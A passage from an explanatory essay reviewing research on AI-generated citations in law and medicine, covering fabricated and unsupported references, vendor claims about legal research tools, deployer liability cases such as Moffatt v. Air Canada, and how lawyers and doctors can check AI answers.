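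Losing clients or the right to practice can easily cost that much, so removal and suspension probably matter more than fines. Judges can also raise the chance of getting caught by rewarding people who check filings. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

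No penalty deters a lawyer who doesn't realize that the material came from AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, which the newspaper understood came from an AI response to an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). The report doesn't settle whether she knew the case came from AI. Harsh sanctions can also hurt a client for the lawyer's errors. *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs* (Berg, 2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal because of a lawyer's deficient briefs.

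Time is a harder problem in medicine. Irons and colleagues measured 33 seconds per correct judgment when the relevant paragraphs were supplied. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients in a morning and checks three claims for each would need 33 minutes, and medical sources are harder to read than news articles. If she had to find the sources herself, she might need the whole morning.

Many people who use AI have no professional to check its answers. According to UNC Law Library, about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database in June 2026 involved people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports 64% for his UK collection, but warns that this doesn't show which group makes more errors. Rule 11 applies to these people too, but they lack the training that justifies the duty, and often can't afford someone who has it. According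 to RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, a Florida court told one such litigant that it would dismiss her pending cases unless a lawyer appeared in them. This protects the court's time, but could leave a person who can't afford a lawyer with no case. Professional rules don't reach a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home, because no professional is involved and the patient doesn't sign anything.

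### When the deployer should answer

Some of these gaps look smaller if responsibility also falls on the deployer, the organization that provides an AI system to its users. The best-known example is Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applying after travel.

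Air Canada's chatbot had cited a real page that contradicted its answer, and one click would have exposed the error. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, and that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to double-check one part of a company's website against another, so the link didn't transfer the duty to check to Moffatt. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

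Willison quotes a more general version of this argument by the security expert Bruce Schneier. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so it should be liable for its AI's mistakes too. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software that lets them avoid blame.

Developers, the companies that build the models, are harder to hold liable. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl checked the claim and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, partly because it had warned users about errors and Riehl hadn't believed the claim. Riehl did what the fourth group asks of professionals, and that prevented most of the harm. The case would have been harder if he had believed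 the answer and acted on it.

It makes sense to divide responsibility according to what each party can prevent. A developer can reduce errors for millions of people, but doesn't know that a certain patient has kidney disease. Her doctor does know, or can find out. The hospital chooses the tool and decides how many patients the doctor sees in a morning, so it should bear some of the blame if the doctor had no time to check the tool's answer.

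Supporters of professional responsibility can accept this division, because making a hospital liable doesn't have to excuse the doctor. They worry that professionals would read less carefully if someone else were liable for the errors. But putting too much blame on professionals risks creating what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. If lawyers and doctors bear every penalty, the companies that sell them tools have less reason to improve those tools. A duty to verify is fairest when the tool puts the supporting passage next to each claim and the employer allows time to read it.

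## Whether citations hold up in medicine

A doctor can check an answer against its sources only if the sources exist and address what the answer says. The case for citations depends on medical references meeting both conditions most of the time. Critics say that chatbots invent many references, and that many of the real ones don't support the claims they are cited for.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, divides the problem into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Researchers have studied the first question most, because anyone can look up a title in PubMed, the US government's free index of biomedical papers. Answering the second requires reading the source, and few studies have tried to answer the third, which requires knowing the patient.

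### Whether the references exist

Models cite least accurately when they answer from memory. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models with web search turned off. On March 10, 2026, they asked each model for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes, brain injuries and prolonged seizures. Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one. They found that 85 (28.3%) didn't exist and another 80 contained errors, ranging from a wrong page number to the wrong authors.

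The prompt prohibited fabricated references but required exactly ten per topic, all from 2020 or later, so a model that could recall only six had to break one of these instructions. The invented references were hard to spot. A missing identifier was a weak warning sign, since 54.1% of them lacked one, compared with 26.0% of the others. Three invented references had a working identifier.

Two other studies tested chatbots as people ordinarily use them. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) had 13 medical librarians ask six tools for papers on two subjects. Every tool except OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, returned invented references. The study came out in October 2026, but the librarians ran their tests in August and September 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

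Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, asked nine chatbots six common patient questions about surgery, with and without the words "Please provide references." They checked 1,249 references and counted both invented and irrelevant ones as hallucinations. Even by that definition, five of the nine chatbots had no hallucinated references.

| Study | When tested | Lowest rate of hallucinated references | Highest rate |
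|---|---|---|---|
| Ettien and colleagues | August–September 2024 | OpenEvidence, 0% | ChatGPT, 81% |
| Sidhu and colleagues | August 2025 | Five chatbots, 0% | Grok 3, 34% |
| Seifi and Seyfi (search off) | March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, 8% | Grok-4, 50% |

Access to search probably explains most of the spread. In one of the two studies that tested Grok 4, it gave the surgeons about 180 references with no hallucinations. In the other, on neurocritical care, search was turned off and half of its references were fabricated. The difference in questions probably mattered less, although papers on appendicitis are much easier to find than papers on brain monitoring.

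In the surgical study, all the hallucinated references came from the four chatbots that gave references only when asked. A chatbot that cites pages by default has usually just fetched them, but one that adds references only on request may be writing them from memory.

The rate of fabricated references also varies by model and topic. Given identical prompts and no search, DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27%. Across the three models tested, the rate was 6.7% for blood pressure after a brain hemorrhage and 50.0% for brain monitoring. The topic figures are rough because each model supplied only ten references per topic.

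Rankings of chatbots don't carry over well from one study to the next. De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, used free chatbots without logging in and asked in Italian for literature reviews citing ten articles. Grok, which ranked near the bottom in other studies, came first, with 71 exact matches out of the 90 articles requested. Perplexity, which invented few or no references in the surgical and library studies, had only 11, partly because it often listed websites and reports instead of articles. A hospital choosing a tool would learn more from testing chatbots on its own staff's questions than from a published ranking.

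A low count of invented references can also mean that a model gave few references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references, depending on the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. That leaves the reader with nothing to check, but it is better than giving plausible references to papers that don't exist.

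The audit that drew the most press attention is harder to interpret. Tiller and colleagues collected 250 answers from five chatbots in February 2025 and published the audit in *BMJ Open* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic. The references had a median completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list.

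The audit tested chatbots from early 2025, which are now nearly two years old, with questions the researchers had written to push them toward misinformation. Its 50% therefore isn't an estimate of how often people get bad medical advice today. The form of the question also made a large difference. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that open-ended questions produced 40 highly problematic answers, about four-fifths of all the answers rated that way.

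Specialized search tools have nearly eliminated invented references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found 49.34% of references on orthopedic guidelines fully correct, but calls that figure an upper bound because that study did not test for support either.

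### Whether the sources support the claims

The best-known test of whether cited sources support an answer is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2025. A language model splits an answer into single medical statements, software downloads the pages that the answer cites, and the model checks whether those pages support each statement. The model's verdicts matched those of a panel of doctors about 88% of the time.

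One study tested seven models on 800 questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

The two figures for GPT-4o together suggest that its unsupported statements were clustered, with several in some answers and none in others. If they were scattered at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only about 17% of the time, but slightly more than half of the answers were. A doctor cannot tell from either average whether a particular answer is fully supported.

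GPT-4o is now an old model, and the largest recent test covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations with scoring rules written by doctors. They used a small model trained to judge whether the pages cited for each statement supported it.

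The judge found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. It was stricter than human coders, who disagreed with it on 19 of 100 sampled statements and found support for 16 of those 19. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

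That estimate leaves out factual statements with no citation, which made up another fifth of the text. Citation recall counts these as failures, and including them lowers the share of supported statements to about 40%. Google also cited nothing in 17.6% of its overviews on high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. Overviews without citations were less common for shorter questions, and HealthBench questions are longer than most searches.

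Results look better when the model has good documents to work from. Zhang and colleagues tested verbatim quotes from heart and diabetes guidelines and found full support for at most 78% of claims. Of about 7,000 claims with a genuine quote, only 2 were contradicted by it. When a claim lacked full support, the quote usually covered part of it and the model had added the rest. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 milligrams of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but didn't mention starting at 12 weeks.

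The AI judge in that test is reasonably trustworthy. On 70 cases, it agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.81 and 0.86, against 0.85 between the humans). But the annotators were two of the researchers. The questions were also easier than real ones, because the researchers had generated them from guidelines they knew contained the answers.

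A system built for rare diseases shows a similar pattern. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a check of 200 claims against the abstracts of the papers they cited. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. The rest were on the right subject but didn't state the claim. In one of the two contradictions, the system gave an antibody's frequency as 6%, but the cited paper gave 4.2%. Some of the missing support was probably in the full papers. The study of trial reports had the same problem, because its judge saw only five passages. But a busy doctor who opens a citation may also read only the abstract.

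These tests produce different failure rates for citations, partly because they define support differently. The aspirin claim passes under a lenient standard that accepts partial support, but fails under a strict one that requires support for every detail. Zhang and colleagues report that 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims passed under the strict standard and 99.7% under the lenient one. The strict standard makes more sense in medicine, because the unsupported detail may be the dose, the timing or the type of patient.

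Evidence on whether OpenEvidence's sources support its answers is thin, considering how many doctors use it. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, cites the company's claim that more than 40% of US physicians consult the tool daily, but found only eleven studies, which varied widely. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of health librarians, describes a study in a clinical pharmacy journal that found inaccuracies in the tool's summaries of its sources. According to the notice, earlier research had largely overlooked this kind of error.

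The most favorable evidence comes from physicians' ratings. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicians rated OpenEvidence highest on five measures, including source quality and verifiability. According to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), OpenEvidence proposed the comparison three days after a less flattering paper appeared, and supplied the more than 600 questions, which came from its own users. Real questions from doctors are valuable, but the company's role in choosing them is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison. Physicians can also rate an answer as easy to verify without verifying it.

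### Support and accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to score the overviews against the doctors' rules, which add or deduct points for specific content. An answer might gain 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In an earlier validation, GPT-4.1 had agreed with doctors slightly better than they agreed with one another.

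An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to how well its citations supported its statements (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that Google's model may answer mainly from memory and look for matching pages afterwards.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for omissions. Citations can support every sentence in an answer about headaches without showing that it should have mentioned a stiff neck. Noise in the two automatic judges would also push the correlation toward zero. The finding means that readers can't take well-supported sentences as a sign of a good answer, but sources may still help them catch false statements.

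False statements were less common than omissions but sometimes serious. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had listed inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one. One claim was that blood tests every two weeks are enough for a drug that can become toxic within days.

### Weak evidence, old guidelines and the wrong patient

In medicine, a source can support a claim and still be too weak to act on. By the 1990s, several large observational studies had linked hormone therapy after menopause to less heart disease. But in the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial with results published in 2002, women taking combined hormones had slightly more heart disease than those on a placebo. An answer written in 2001 could have cited real papers from leading journals that supported its claims and still been wrong about how the drugs affect heart disease.

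Guideline writers choose words to convey how good the evidence is. In American heart guidelines, "is recommended" marks a strong recommendation and "may be reasonable" a weak one. A model that paraphrases "may be reasonable" as "should" turns an option into an instruction. Zhang and colleagues call this strength inflation, and it accounted for about a tenth of the cases in which Claude Opus 5's quotes fell short.

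Ratings of websites don't capture the strength of evidence. Overviews cited commercial health publishers, such as WebMD, more often than ordinary Google results did, and their sources scored a little lower on four of six standard measures of credibility. But those measures mostly cover whether a page names its author, dates its content and discloses its funding. Overviews whose sources did better on one widely used set of these criteria were, if anything, very slightly less accurate. Clinicians in the surgical study rated each source instead, and their ratings showed that a model can invent few references and still cite poor ones. ChatGPT-5 invented almost no references but averaged only 2.39 out of 5 for source quality, partly because it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers, while Grok 3 invented a third of its references but averaged 4.28 for the real ones.

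Guidelines also go out of date piece by piece, which makes old advice harder to notice than a retracted paper. The collection that Zhang and colleagues used includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2025 guideline on high blood pressure. The 2019 guideline advises drugs for many people with moderately raised blood pressure if their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. The 2025 guideline uses a new risk calculator and a threshold of 7.5%. Much of the rest of the 2019 document is still sound, so software can't simply reject every quotation from it. Official web pages can also disappear. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links, but some links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had stopped working.

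It is hardest to check whether the evidence applies to the person asking, as in the case of the woman with kidney disease and the potassium salt. That depends partly on where the person is. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and gave their locations. They rated 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but results for the United States matched management guidelines better than those for the other countries. Most references in the surgical study came from the United States or Britain. A doctor in Kenya may get an accurate summary of American advice that assumes a scanner her hospital doesn't have.

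The audit of AI Overviews supports the same conclusion. Clinical scores were lowest for a group of questions that included those needing advice suited to local conditions and those needing more details from the patient, which a citation can't supply if the system never asked for them.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

The strongest evidence on what happens when ordinary people use medical chatbots comes from a randomized trial that did not test citations. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems they might face at home. They asked participants to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and to choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used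 whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were worse at naming conditions than the group without a chatbot and no better at deciding what to do.

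Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models failed to mention a relevant condition in about a quarter to a third of them, often because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Many users who did see a relevant condition left it out of their answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which about a third were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was told to call for emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

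Bean and colleagues didn't compare answers with and without citations, so their trial can't show whether citations help or hurt, but it suggests a limit on how much they could help. A link might have helped a user take a correct suggestion seriously or spot a wrong one, but it couldn't have supplied a symptom the user never mentioned. Even if citations had led every user to adopt any relevant condition that appeared in the conversation, the success rate would have been roughly 70%, well below what the models achieved alone.

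Many people in the comparison group searched the web, but the trial can't separate the effect of having sources from the effects of choosing their own search terms, seeing several pages and drawing on what they already knew. The models are old, and users may get better questions from newer ones. A more durable finding is that neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do, so a high score for citation support may not predict it either.

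### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would vary only the citations. Patients and doctors would see the same answers from a current tool, some correct and some containing a known error. One group would see no sources, a second ordinary links, and a third the supporting passage beside each claim. Researchers would record who opened a source, how long they spent on it and, above all, what they decided to do.

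A trial of citations in medicine would need to include some errors that readers could catch by checking the cited page, such as a wrong dose, and some that they couldn't, such as an outdated guideline or advice that doesn't suit the patient. It would also need correct answers, because citations that made people reject sound advice could do as much harm as citations that made them accept bad advice. Some doctors should work under the time limits of a normal clinic, and some patients should describe their symptoms in their own words.

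Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 30% of people would act on a dangerous error when they see no sources. Researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is close to the total in Bean and colleagues' trial. For material, researchers could use the data Agnoli and colleagues have published, which include more than 450 real overviews that GPT-4.1 flagged for a claim doctors had warned against. Doctors would need to confirm the flags before anyone used the overviews in a trial.

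## Whether citations hold up in legal research

Law should be an easier test for AI citations than medicine. US court decisions are cited by volume, series of law reports and page. For example, 995 F.2d 348 refers to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, which begins on page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*'s second series. Court decisions are public, and a lawyer with a good database can open one in seconds.

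The companies that sell those databases said that connecting a language model to them would nearly end hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations," and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero." In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three tools from the two companies and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

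Models need help with case law. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to supply cases without a database, and 20 of them had misleading-answer rates above 94% on tasks that required finding the right authority. Models do better when they can choose which cases to cite. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents, and measured the share of citations that led to no case or to a case with a different name. That share fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

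### How the vendors' tools did

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them before the main test, so that they couldn't later keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy were about law that differs between courts or has changed. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

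In spring 2024 the researchers put these questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides by the company's lawyers. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without search.

The researchers scored every answer by hand. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained nothing false. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support its main claims or didn't apply to the question. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another scorer, working only from the written rules, agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of 48 sampled answers.

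The last column below is worked out from the others.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it seldom gave a complete answer. Westlaw's tool had more chances to make a mistake because it wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

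### Real cases that don't support the claim

One Westlaw answer stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a 2007 case about the online game Second Life, had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created there. The case is real, and the opinion contains words to that effect. But the court was describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant, and took no such position itself. A lawyer who searched the opinion for those words would have to read the surrounding text to see that the promise was Linden's.

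Other answers reversed the outcome of a case. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* for a finding that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was unenforceable, but the appeals court had overturned that finding. This kind of mistake is easy to make in law because an opinion usually recounts the lower court's ruling and both sides' arguments before giving the court's decision. The page may well state clearly the opposite of what the court held.

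*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 933 court matters in which someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support.

### What the vendors said

Thomson Reuters at first refused the researchers access to its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. A company spokesperson told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that this product wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes. The objection was fair, and the company then provided access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

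Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90%, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, and they don't claim that those questions are typical. Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. Both results could be right, but even the company's own tests imply an error rate of about 10%, well above "nearly zero."

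LexisNexis publicized the comparison, in which its tool did best. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says the company promises "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free." This seems to mean that the links lead to real documents. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard. The researchers also quoted a sentence on the LexisNexis page that promised "hallucination-free" citations, which now reads "authority-backed" instead.

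The vendors' best argument is that lawyers will catch the errors. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) writes for Thomson Reuters that a wrong reference in a correct answer does little harm, because anyone who reads the case will notice. He concedes that when the whole answer is wrong, reading the cited sources doesn't always reveal it. Some people also don't read the sources. Demir cites an October 2026 federal court order about someone who copied statements of law from Westlaw's AI into court filings and admitted not checking them.

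### A trial with law students

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested what people produce with these tools in a randomized trial of 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan. The study was first released as a working paper in 2025. Each student did six assignments, such as writing a legal memo or an email to a client. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, explains that the students did two without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. Vincent AI is vLex's retrieval tool, which works from legal sources. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

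These are the working paper's main results, mostly from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025):

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

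Vincent, a tool with access to legal sources, improved law students' work less than a reasoning model without them. Vincent made the work clearer, better organized and more professional, but it did little for accuracy, and on one assignment accuracy fell, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The reasoning model also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments.

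vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertises that Vincent hallucinated less than the students did alone, but the difference was a single hallucination. The gap between 3 and 11 is more suggestive. If both tools were equally prone to hallucinate and each error were independent, a split that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. The published article says more cautiously that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations."

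The trial can't isolate the effect of citations, because the two tools also differed in underlying models and prompts. Both tools date from 2024. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study, and OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access.

### The Vals report

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a larger comparison, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. It covers three specialized legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without being told who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities for 40% and presentation for 10%.

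The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The specialized tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% on accuracy, but the specialized tools scored six points higher on authorities. Scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers probably lost some points because their shorter answers left out parts of the model answer.

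These figures are shares of the available points, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. They also can't show how often a tool relied on bad law, because an answer could earn two of the three points for authority even if it cited a lower court, a court whose decisions weren't binding or a superseded law.

The biggest companies are missing from Vals AI's latest benchmark. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals lets any vendor do this, so the published scores could overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is one of its customers.

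### What a working link can't show

A tool could have perfect citation precision, with every citation supporting its statement, and still give bad legal advice. One reason is that the cited case may no longer be good law. Lexis+ AI described a California rule that let police search a car for a driver's identification, with a working link to *People v. Lopez*, the decision that abolished the rule.

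Whether a case is good law also depends on the date. Ask Practical Law AI stated that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Magesh and colleagues marked this as a hallucination because the cited article said that the appeals court there had struck down the federal ban. The US Supreme Court reversed that court in June 2024, about two months after the test, which made the article outdated and the answer roughly right.

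Even good law may not bind the court hearing the case. A federal trial judge in Georgia has to follow the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, but doesn't have to follow another trial judge's ruling. Lexis+ AI reported that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled how an employee must prove retaliation for taking medical leave. It cited a recent appeals court decision on one side and two older trial court rulings on the other as if they carried equal weight, but the appeals court decision was binding.

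A rule can be valid and binding and still not apply to the person asking. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A chatbot could say yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline, but the next part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

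The quoted words may also come from outside the court's holding, the part of the decision that later courts have to follow. They could be from a lawyer's argument, as with Linden's announcement, or from a dissent. A dissent is normally printed with the majority opinion and shares its citation, so the link and the quotation can both be accurate even though the judge who wrote the words disagreed with the court's decision.

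A link to one case can't show that no other case contradicts it. This matters in court, because American lawyers generally have to disclose a binding decision that directly contradicts their position if the other side has missed it.

Models are also poor at recognizing when none of the cases they are given fits. Demir, a researcher at the University at Albany, removed the description of a cited case's holding from passages of court opinions and asked models to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct choice. Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most of the models were small or cheap, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at a low setting, so stronger models may do better.

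### What a citator adds

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still good law. The main American citators are Shepard's, part of Lexis, and KeyCite, part of Westlaw. They list the later decisions that cite a case and mark the case with a symbol. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) explains that a later court may overrule a case, criticize its reasoning or distinguish it, meaning the court finds that it doesn't apply to a new set of facts.

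The symbols are a starting point. A red flag in KeyCite means a case is no longer good law on at least one point, and the lawyer has to find out which. A favorable symbol can also mislead. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a positive Shepard's symbol. But the answer relied on that opinion's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the older decision that the Court had overruled.

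Building a citator into an AI tool can make checking harder. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag. If so, readers had no link to check for the claims most likely to be false.

A citator helps lawyers find contrary authority because it lists later decisions that mention a case, including those that disagree with it. It won't find an opposing decision that never mentions the case, and a lawyer can't tell from a general warning symbol whether the case binds a particular court.

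### Whether spot checks are enough

A lawyer has to read every case cited in a court filing. It is less clear whether spot checks are enough for other work, such as an internal memo. Dahn argues that lawyers would need to check every answer even if only 1% had errors, and the arithmetic supports this. If a memo has 30 citations, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. If exactly one is wrong, a lawyer who reads six at random has only a 20% chance of finding it.

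Spot checks are better for measuring a tool's error rate than for making a single memo safe. If a firm reads 300 randomly chosen citations and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This estimate applies only to similar questions, and only until the vendor changes the product.

Lawyers would catch more errors if software could direct them to the answers most likely to be wrong. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second, much cheaper model chose the same option. This cut accepted wrong answers from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but raised the share sent for unnecessary review from 3.0% to 12.7%. The remaining errors were questions where both models chose the same wrong holding, so a lawyer who read only the flagged answers would miss them.

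Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84.4% of the errors, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Judging by its combined accuracy score, about six in ten of its flags were false alarms, though some may have been genuine mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work, where errors are rarer than in a test.

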